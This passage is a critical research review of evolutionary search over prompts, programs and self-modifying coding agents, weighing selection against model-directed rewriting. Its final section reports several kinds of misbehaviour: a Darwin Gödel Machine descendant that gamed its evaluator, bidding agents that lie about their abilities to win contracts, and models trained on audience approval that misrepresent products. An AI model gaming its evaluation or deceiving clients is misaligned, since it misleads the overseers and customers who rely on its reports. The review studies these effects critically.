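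GEPA chooses each parent from the prompts that score best, or tie for best, on at least one scoring task, after discarding any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. Suppose that prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, B solves only task 4, and C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA discards C because A solves every task that C does. A leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If GEPA always chose the prompt with the highest average, it would never use B and would lose whatever in B solves task 4.

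Agrawal and colleagues print every prompt in one line of descent. The task is to turn a user's private query into a request that an outside model can answer without learning anything personal about the user. The original prompt contains little more than this instruction and scores 82.26. The first rewrite is a page of instructions about replacing names, dates, places and web links with general terms, and it scores 90.99. The next version adds lessons that evidently come from particular queries, such as replacing a university's course code with a general description of the course, and scores 94.44. Another rewrite adds advice on confidential client matters and scores 94.67. A later version includes a person's name as an example of what to remove.

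Most of the improvement along this line came from the first rewrite, when the original prompt was the only one to start from. Agrawal and colleagues chose the line because it led to the best prompt, so the line probably makes each rewrite look more reliable than it was.

### Gains, budgets and new tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other methods on six benchmarks, covering questions that need several documents, fact checking, mathematics, instruction following and privacy. MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples. TextGrad revises prompts using written criticism. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompts. All scores in the table come from test questions that the optimisers had not used.

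| Method | Qwen3 8B, average score | GPT-4.1 Mini, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.14 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GEPA, prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B | 54.85 | 62.03 |

GEPA needed between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, where a rollout is one attempt at one task, including the scoring. MIPROv2 had about the same budget, and GRPO used 24,000. Most of GEPA's rollouts went into scoring candidates for selection. Mutation took few rollouts, and GEPA needed only 79 to 737 on learning tasks to reach its best prompts.

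GRPO did, however, beat GEPA by 38 to 32 per cent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, although that test has only 30 different problems. The main results also give only one score per method and benchmark, with no measure of variation between runs. All the GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini together cost $86, so repeating them would have been affordable.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that a prompt carries a heritable advantage. Prompts evolved on the small Qwen model raised the score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from evolving prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Half of the 9 points come from one benchmark, HotpotQA, where the system has to find several Wikipedia articles. The evolved prompt for that benchmark tells the model to search for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question, which is good advice for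 any model.

Other evolved prompts transfer less well to new tasks. On an instruction-following test with kinds of instruction that the training tasks lacked, a variant of GEPA that also combines prompts from different lineages scored 28.23 with Qwen, while the original prompts scored 36.90. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on two successive sets of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly through lessons named after individual tasks, and the lessons from the first set hurt performance on later tasks.

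### How much of this is selection

These results show that prompts differ in performance, that the differences persist when prompts are copied, and that selecting prompts by score can improve performance on new questions. They provide much less evidence about how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much comes from rewriting by a model that knows the goal.

Agrawal and colleagues kept GEPA's method of rewriting prompts the same and varied how it chose which prompts to rewrite. On four benchmarks, GEPA's own selection rule gained 12.44 points over the original prompts, always rewriting the prompt with the best average score gained 6.05, and keeping a small group of top scorers gained 5.11. The selection rule therefore matters, unless the gap is due to chance. But all three rules favour high scorers, and a new version always has to beat its parent, so the comparison doesn't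 include an unselected population.

*P^2O* (2026) instead varied the model that rewrote the prompts. Under the same selection procedure, a stronger model's prompts averaged 24.4 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with 16.2 per cent for a weaker model's. The advantage disappeared and even reversed when the researchers also trained the weights of the model that used the prompts.

*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) includes a random walk of five edits, which is close to a neutral control. A search that kept the two best prompts at each step consistently beat the random walk on the development questions. This is partly because the search chose prompts by their scores on those same questions, and some of those scores were high by chance. The advantage shrank on test questions, which the paper attributes to noisy scoring. The searches also ran for only two steps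 each.

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) uses a cruder operator, deleting tokens, and provides evidence that selection alone can improve prompts. Its simplest version goes through a prompt from left to right and removes a token whenever the score is better without it. The deletions involve no understanding of the task, so the gains must come from keeping the ones that help. The paper reports that even this version is competitive with earlier search methods on several tasks.

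### Blind and directed mutation

Biologists call mutation blind when the chance that a mutation occurs doesn't depend on whether it would be useful. Blind mutations needn't be equally likely, and most of them may be harmful. Mutation is directed when the process that produces variants uses information about what would succeed. Deleting tokens in a fixed order is blind. Promptbreeder's operators are partly directed, because the rewriting model's input includes the problem but rarely the parent's errors. GEPA's mutation is strongly directed, because the model's input includes the failures it is supposed to repair.

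Directed mutation undermines the most useful part of the analogy with microbes, which is the inference from adaptation to selection. In Lenski's flasks, adaptation is evidence of selection because random mutations alone would hardly ever add up to faster growth on glucose. A prompt can adapt without selection, even in a population of one, when a model reads three errors and writes a rule that prevents them. GEPA combines such revisions with selection among the resulting prompts.

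*Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts under GEPA roughly doubled in length and moved in a consistent direction, as measured by a numerical representation of their meaning. GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include all the niche and domain-specific facts it can find, which is enough to explain the added length. The increase therefore does not necessarily indicate selection for longer prompts, though a similar trend in a microbial population would suggest selection.

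Evolving prompts to lower a score doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to find harmless-looking additions to prompts that make a model fail. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76 to 10 per cent. This would be strong evidence of selection if the rewriting had been blind to the goal, but the rewriting model was trying to lower the score.

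Researchers disagree about whether to call these methods evolution or search. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt as evolutionary processes, and on that view an informed mutation operator makes evolution faster. Lewontin's conditions support this reading, since they don't require variation to be blind. *p1* (2026) classifies the same two systems as search. That fits how their designers use them, since they fix one objective in advance, maximise it within a budget, and throw away the population once they have the best prompt.

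Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them matters only if someone takes the word "evolution" as a reason to credit selection with the result. An experiment could vary selection and informed mutation separately. One version of GEPA would choose parents and survivors at random but let the rewriting model read the real errors. Another would select as usual but show the model errors from unrelated tasks. Comparing both with the full system over several replicate runs would show how much each cause contributes, and whether selection adds more when mutations are informed.

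## Evolutionary search for programs and coding agents

Researchers also evolve computer programs, which are better suited than prompts to separating the effects of selection from those of informed rewriting. Many programs construct a mathematical object that a computer can check exactly, whereas a prompt's score depends on how a model happens to answer. Several groups have analysed complete records of these searches or compared them with simpler methods that don't choose parents by score.

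### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs to solve mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only for up to six dimensions.

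FunSearch searches for a program that builds the set of points. The user writes the program's skeleton, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, and at first it gives every point the same priority. The user also supplies an evaluator, which runs the program and scores the result.

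The system keeps working programs in a database divided into subpopulations, or islands. At each step it picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring short programs with high scores. It places them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as successive versions, and a language model writes the next version. The evaluator runs the new program. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system adds it to the database with its score. From time to time the system ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half and restarts them with copies of top programs from the other half. This lets a good program spread without taking over the whole database at once. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

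Selection therefore acts on whole islands as well as on single programs. In the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes never copied or discarded groups. The islands are not replicate runs, because after a few restarts they may all descend from the same program, whereas Lenski's flasks never exchange cells. Mutation is partly directed, because the model can compare the better of the two programs with the worse one. Unlike in GEPA, it gets no information about why the worse one failed.

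In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, where the previous best had 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily verify the result by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. The output is a program and not just a list of points, so people can also read it. On a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that an evolved program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and they used this symmetry to find larger constructions.

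*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, presented a successor to FunSearch. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it can evolve entire codebases instead of single functions, and it combines a fast model that proposes many ideas with a stronger one that proposes fewer and better ones. The loop is otherwise much like FunSearch's. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system samples earlier programs and prompts, has the models write changes, and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. The system preserves variety with islands or MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as each length, instead of only the best overall.

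Other searches have since matched or overtaken some of AlphaEvolve's results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares AlphaEvolve's results on nine problems with those of searches that cost $20 each, and the cheaper searches did at least as well on four. On the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii, AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, reached 2.63598. AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, still looks out of reach for small budgets. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, and the best of the cheap searches found 438.

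*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as mimicking natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function. Because the user normally provides the evaluator, the process is closer to selective breeding. In the product that Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* documents, the user also sets the criteria. Finding good criteria can be the hardest part. In the projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) examines, experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide the search to valid solutions.

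### What the edits do

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a collection of complete records from 121 searches of 100 steps each, because a final score doesn't show how a search reached it. The searches used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA), with GEPA rewriting code instead of prompts. The 16 tasks were six mathematical constructions in Python and ten C++ problems from programming contests. Five models wrote the edits. The records include the parents, prompts and scores of 10,672 programs.

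Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types.

| Type of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings, while the algorithm stays the same |
| Local refinement | Details within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm, in favour of a different approach |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones |
| Efficiency | The same results at lower cost |
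| Bug fix | A defect, such as a missing check |
| Pruning | Part of the program disappears |
| Refactor | The arrangement of the code, with no effect on behaviour |
| External dependency | The libraries that the program uses |

A language model assigned the labels, and two thirds of the edits received more than one. The paper's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed completely on 74.5 per cent of them.

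Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but some other types were more likely to raise the score. The paper reports this as an odds ratio, the odds that an edit of one type improves the score divided by the odds for other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If 20 per cent of the other edits improved the score, these ratios would mean that about 47, 29 and 28 per cent of the edits of these three types did.

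The largest of the three ratios is also the least reliable. It comes from only 104 edits, and external dependency is the only label on which the author and the model agreed poorly. In the paper's example, the edit that introduces a new library also replaces a placeholder comment with more than a hundred lines of code, so almost any working program would have been an improvement.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most gains come from a few rare types of edit, but their figures don't quite support this. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type overall, and it was 1.32 times as frequent among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, so it must also have been the most common type among the record-setting edits. An edit of a rare type is more likely to succeed, but the search makes so many small adjustments that they account for many of the records.

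### Short lineages and returning lines

The best programs had few ancestors. The median chain of parents from the best program back to the start was four steps long on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones, although each search ran for 100 steps. The typical search found its best program about halfway through on the contest problems and three quarters of the way through on the mathematical ones. Most of the programs it wrote were not ancestors of the best one.

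Pelleriti and colleagues treat this as a sign of inefficiency, but short lineages would also occur without any selection. Suppose that each new program picks its parent at random from all earlier ones. The expected number of steps between the k-th new program and the start is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is about 4.5 for the 49th program and 4.9 for the 75th. The observed medians of four and six are close to this, so the length of a lineage says little about whether the search chose its parents well. It does limit how much could accumulate. Five or so edits in a row leave little room for long sequences of small improvements like those in Lenski's flasks.

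Searches also keep restoring code that they had deleted. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines that an edit added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. The median gap between deletion and return was five steps. In one search, an edit changed the cooling rate setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few steps later another edit changed it back, and the original line was then deleted and restored once more. Similarly, in the chains of Gurkan and colleagues, a model alternated between two programs when there was no selection.

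The 30 per cent figure includes more than the identical lines described in the abstract. According to the appendix, it also counts lines that match except for their numbers, and lines that contain only a comment. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which isn't surprising because the stock of deleted lines that a new line can match only grows. The paper gives no rate for coincidental matches, such as when two unrelated edits contain the same common one-line statement. Restoring a line also isn't always wasted effort, since undoing a bad change is sensible.

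### Scores that don't carry over

The contest problems have a public score, which guides the search, and a private one, which the organisers calculate on test cases that aren't used in the search. Pelleriti and colleagues calculated private scores for 30 combinations of search and problem in which the public score had risen. In total, the private score improved in nine cases, got worse in nine and didn't change in twelve. They write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, but by their own counts for each framework, three did.

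The losses could be large. On one problem, OpenEvolve's best program gained 1,606 points on the contest's private rating scale, while ShinkaEvolve's best program lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. On another problem, OpenEvolve's best program lost 1,995 points. Selection acted on the quantity that the experimenters measured, but in 21 of 30 cases the quantity they cared about did not improve with it.

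### Replaying a breakthrough

EvoTrace stores every prompt, so Pelleriti and colleagues could rerun important moments in a search with a tool called EvoReplay. They chose 36, mostly steps at which a search had found a new best program, and gave a model the original prompt ten times for each. In the median case, all ten new programs ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but none was identical to the original. The median score of the new programs was 76 per cent of the original score.

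The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. However, the 76 per cent figure compares each new program with the record, not with the record's parent. Suppose a parent scored 90, its record-setting offspring scored 100, and the replays typically score 92. The replays reach 92 per cent of the original score but only a fifth of the gain. If the parent had scored 80, a replay at 76 per cent of the record would score below the unedited parent. Some shortfall is expected, though, because the researchers looked mainly at records, and repeated draws from the same distribution should usually fall short of its best result. Estimating how much of a breakthrough was luck would require the parents' scores as well as the replays'.

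EvoReplay resembles the replays that Lenski's group ran from frozen bacteria, but it repeats only a single copying step, whereas in Lenski's replays whole populations evolved again through mutation and selection. The bacterial equivalent would be to thaw one cell, let it divide ten times and examine the daughters. EvoReplay measures what the mutation operator tends to produce in a given situation, but does not show whether the search would have found the same route again.

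It also can't show how an earlier edit made a later one more likely. The bacterial replays helped show this for citrate feeding, and a similar test would be simple to run on programs. A researcher could restart a search many times from the saved state at steps 20, 40 and 60 and count how often the breakthrough occurred. If the frequency jumped after a particular edit, that edit was probably a precondition. EvoTrace already contains the programs and scores needed for these restarts.

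Replaying evolution on a computer has some advantages over reviving frozen cells. The experimenter can restore an identical prompt, whereas thawed cells need a day to recover. The experimenter can also replace the model alone, which amounts to changing the mutation operator in the middle of a lineage. The main risk is that a company withdraws the model that wrote the original edits, after which nobody can repeat them exactly.

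### How much parameter tuning can recover

Many of the edits only changed numbers, so Pelleriti and colleagues asked how far a search over numbers alone would get. They treat a program p as a structure s with a list of adjustable numbers θ, so that p = s(θ). If f is the score, then tuning a fixed structure s₀ can reach at most

f*_BO(s₀) = max over θ of f(s₀(θ))

and the difference between the final score of the evolutionary search and this maximum is the tuning gap,

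Δ(s₀) = f*_evo − f*_BO(s₀)

A large positive gap means the search found a better structure than s₀. If the gap is zero or negative, choosing better numbers in s₀ would have done at least as well as the search. BO stands for Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that tries some settings, estimates statistically how the score depends on them, and uses the estimate to choose the next setting.

The researchers tuned 36 programs taken from the middle of evolutionary runs. For each program, a language model picked out up to eight adjustable numbers, and an optimiser had 24 attempts to improve them. The score rose in 22 cases, stayed the same in eight and fell in six. Of the 15 tuned programs that could be compared with the final result of the run they came from, 13 were at least as good. The biggest difference was on a version of Heilbronn's triangle problem, which involves placing points so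 that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The full search ended at 0.521, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

This is good evidence that much of the later part of a mathematical run consists of adjusting numbers, and that a cheaper method does this better. But the search had produced the structure of the tuned programs, so this isn't evidence against evolutionary search as a whole. One could measure the search's contribution by tuning the starting program in the same way and seeing how far it falls short.

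### Searching without choosing parents by score

Pelleriti and colleagues examined where the effort goes in evolutionary searches. Gideoni and colleagues asked whether simpler methods would do as well with the same budget. In the simpler of their two baselines, a language model writes many independent programs and the researchers keep the best. In the other, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes a set of programs, then another after seeing a random selection of those that ran without errors. The researchers keep the best after a few rounds.

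The sequential method is close to a neutral control. Programs have offspring, and broken programs drop out, but a program's score doesn't affect whether the model sees it. Selection by score happens only at the end. If evolutionary search depends mainly on choosing good parents, this method should do clearly worse.

| Tasks | Evolutionary system | Independent samples did as well or better | Sequential samples did as well or better |
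|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| Ten contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

The sequential method, which builds on randomly chosen earlier programs, didn't do clearly worse on any of the three sets of tasks. It kept up with AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions. Independent samples did poorly against AIDE, so being able to build on earlier programs seems to help in those competitions.

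On the mathematical problems, the prompt and the formulation of the problem affected results more than the search method did. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes hints, such as placing larger circles at the centre and smaller ones at the edges. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The formulation mattered for an uncertainty inequality, which limits how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be. AlphaEvolve had lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem themselves, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

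They also tested the design of scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to solve a problem, but the scores were noisy. The scaffolds that scored best on the questions used for choosing them lost more than 10 percentage points on a fresh set, while a simple majority vote over repeated answers lost about five. When they evaluated each scaffold ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 per cent chance of beating the one from independent sampling. The search had largely selected scaffolds with lucky scores, as a tournament between prompts does when it uses too few questions.

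These comparisons are limited evidence. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of cost, so any single win or loss may be chance. The contest results use the public score, which Pelleriti and colleagues later showed to be unreliable. A budget of $20 may also be too small for selection to help. On the kissing number, where a good program has to extend earlier constructions, all three methods ended far below AlphaEvolve's 593. However, selection may not explain that gap, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

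Later work partly supports the baselines. Gideoni and colleagues point to a paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment. Pelleriti and colleagues write that evolutionary systems sometimes have clear advantages over independent sampling, but that these depend heavily on the task, the starting program and the model. ShinkaEvolve may also not be the strongest system to compare against. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The sequential baseline did as well as ShinkaEvolve on about the same share of problems, so a direct comparison between CodeEvolve and the sequential baseline would be useful.

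### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the systems above, a separate language model rewrites the programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), the programs are coding agents, and each agent writes its own offspring. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

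The heritable unit is the agent's Python code, including its tools, prompts and workflow. The underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 steps, the system picks a parent from its archive. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough, and sometimes on a larger set.

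The archive holds every agent that still works and can still edit code. In the main run, about half of the new agents met this condition, and the system discarded the rest. Archived agents are never removed, so selection among them acts only through the choice of parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. If the weight were exactly the score divided by one plus the number of offspring, an agent with a score of 50 per cent and four offspring would have a weight of 0.1. An agent with a score of 30 per cent and no offspring would have a weight of 0.3, making it three times as likely to reproduce. Any ancestor can reproduce again within the same run, whereas Lenski's group revives frozen ancestors for separate tests and replays.

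The two benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The successful agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace single passages, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. About a third of the gain on the 50 tasks didn't carry over to the full set, as one would expect when a search picks the best of many agents on a small test.

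Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model inside the evolved agent. On SWE-bench the improvements remained, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent against 19.0 for the original. On Polyglot they almost disappeared, with a gain of little more than one point for each of two models. Zhang and colleagues describe both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but on Polyglot the search seems mostly to have adapted the agent to o3-mini, the model that powered it in the search's tests. In a separate case study on hallucination, one descendant obtained its score by gaming the evaluator.

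### Removing the archive or self-modification

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to see what mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always copies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes all offspring | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

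Without the archive there was almost no progress. In this version, a single lineage of agents keeps modifying itself whether or not the last change helped, as long as the agent can still edit code. This resembles the program chains of Gurkan and colleagues, except that the agent is told its goal and can read its own failures. Informed rewriting alone was evidently not enough here. The result seems to contradict Gideoni and colleagues, whose sequential method did well enough without selecting parents by score. But their method wrote many programs in every round, while a single lineage has to build on each bad change.

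The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Taking away the archive removes both the preference for high scorers and the ability to go back to an earlier agent. A neutral control would keep the archive and pick parents at random. None of the ablations does this.

Stronger selection isn't necessarily better. The version that always copied the best agent scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench than the full system. The best agent in the full run had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a search that copied only the current leader would have abandoned both.

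The remaining ablation tests whether agents become better at modifying agents. When the original agent wrote all offspring, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Roughly 60 per cent of the gain therefore didn't need self-modification. The rest may come from evolved agents writing better offspring because they are better programmers.

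How far to trust these results depends on how much the scores vary between runs. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the reduced versions' scores of 28 and 30 per cent are well outside its usual range. The differences on Polyglot are likely to be real if the reduced versions vary about as much. On SWE-bench, where one run takes about two weeks, there is only one comparison.

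### When an agent's score mispredicts its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself, and *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the system's progress depends on this being true. Writing a patch for a software library and redesigning a coding agent are related but different skills. An agent can also score well because it inherited good tools from its parent.

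Wenyi Wang and colleagues presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it judges an agent by its whole clade because benchmark performance doesn't match an agent's potential for self-improvement. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a notion that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces to the biologist Huxley.

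Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its two offspring solve 30 and 35. Agent B solves only 40, but its offspring solve 55 and 60. A ranks higher by its own score, but B ranks higher by the clade measure, because B and its offspring solved 155 of 300 tasks (52 per cent), while A and its offspring solved 115 (38 per cent).

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each clade's true success rate, draws a random value from each distribution, and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw even if its first results were poor. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade value of every agent would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

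In the Price equation, choosing parents by their own score affects only the covariance term. The next generation also depends on Δz, the change in score from parent to offspring. Δz differs between agents because they write their own offspring, so an agent with a lower score but a better Δz can be the better parent. Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts spread for a similar reason, though they were selected indirectly, through the task-prompts they produced.

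The two dips in the ancestry of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent fit this picture, but they are only two cases from one run. A more direct check would use the run's archive to measure how strongly an agent's own score correlates with the average score of its descendants, across all agents with several offspring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for self-modification, and it stays the same throughout. *Hyperagents* instead makes that procedure part of the agent's code, so the mutation operator can evolve along with everything else.

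## Whether competition favours deception and other harmful traits

Evolutionary searches for better programs sometimes produce harmful behaviour by accident, as when one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its evaluator. Other researchers have set up competition to see whether it makes language model agents lie, collude or mislead an audience. Their results bear most directly on Hendrycks's prediction, and some of their papers describe them in evolutionary terms. But in the four main experiments, the agents change by rewriting their own instructions, learning from the record of earlier rounds, or going through further training, and no agent leaves more copies than another.

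Even without selection among agents, an agent can learn from feedback that lying wins contracts. This supports the claim that the situation rewards lying. Deception evolves, by contrast, when liars multiply at the expense of honest agents, which can happen even if no individual changes its behaviour. The two processes call for different precautions, because a developer who freezes an agent's instructions prevents it from revising them but does not prevent selection. The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not learn from experience.

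### Agents that bid for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a client's contract. Each of the 50 scenarios contains a public request from the client and a private profile of each bidder's real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays the client and is given only what the bidders write. A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, is also given the profiles and counts false claims, but does not affect who wins.

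After a session, the agent reads the record, including its rival's statements, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues allowed one such revision and ran the experiment three times with each of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The averages over the six models are:

| Instructions and stage | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Share of turns with a false claim |
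|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception not mentioned, before revision | 6% | 88% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Deception not mentioned, after revision | 37% | 94% | 3.7 | 63% |
| Deception allowed, before revision | 7% | 94% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Deception allowed, after revision | 41% | 95% | 3.8 | 76% |

The agents lied in almost every session before they had revised anything, so the experiment can't show that competition gave rise to deception. It does show that agents lied somewhat more and won far more often after one revision. The amount of lying doesn't explain the wins. Agents that had permission to deceive but had not yet revised their instructions lied in 67 per cent of turns and won 7 per cent of bids, while revised agents without permission lied in 63 per cent of turns and won 37 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents won by refining their lies. That may be right, but the agents may instead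 have learned something else from the rival's bid, such as which strengths to emphasise. Lying was at least part of what they learned, since Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80 per cent of turns after unguided revision.

Ying and colleagues also steered some revisions towards honesty and others towards deception. After honesty-guided revision, Gemini won every bid, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. The false claims in the honesty-guided sessions appeared in only about 40 per cent of turns. Ying and colleagues attribute the high count to the extra rhetoric that honesty requires. Since the measure counts false claims, a simpler reading is that the guided agents weren't honest.

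The claim that deception generalises better than honesty rests on a test that applied strategies from one scenario to nine new ones. Unrevised agents won 11 to 22 per cent of their bids in the new scenarios. Qwen won all of its bids after deception-guided revision and 67 per cent after honesty-guided revision. If each rate is based on nine bids, that is nine wins against six, and two equally good strategies would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

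The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a game theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Testing this would require a population of deceivers, a few honest newcomers, and a rule for which agents get copied. The client in the arena also never learns what the winner can really do. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term reputation.

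### Counting copies

The Price equation gives a quick test for selection among agents. If every agent stays in the population and none is copied, each leaves exactly one "copy", its own later self. Since the number of copies doesn't vary, its covariance with any trait is zero, and the transmission term accounts for any change in the trait. In the bidding experiment, it accounts for the entire rise from 48 to 63 per cent in the share of turns with a false claim.

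The same table allows a rough estimate of the effect of selection. If users had moved between the six models in proportion to the bids each won, the average share of deceptive turns would have fallen by about half a percentage point before revision and risen by about one point after it. After revision, GPT-5 lied most and won most, which would have raised the average, but Grok 4 lied least and still won more than the average, which would have partly offset the rise. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, and they differ in much besides honesty. Still, a single revision moved the average by 15 points, so learning can have a large effect even when selection has a very small one.

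A proper test would run four populations from the same mixture of honest and deceptive bidders:

| | Instructions stay fixed | Agents revise their instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents leave copies | Drift only | Drift and learning |
| Winners leave copies | Selection and drift | Selection, drift and learning |

If deception spreads among bidders with fixed instructions when winners are copied but not when randomly chosen agents are copied, competition selects for it. Comparing fixed with revisable instructions shows what learning adds. The experimenters would also need some agents to revise their instructions without seeing any record of wins and losses, because a model may make a bid bolder whenever it rewrites one. Starting with a mixture of honest and deceptive bidders matters because selection has little variation to act on if 88 per cent of sessions already contain a lie.

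### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for harm from training rather than from self-revision. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all run on GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on only the message that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

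Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over 50% | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
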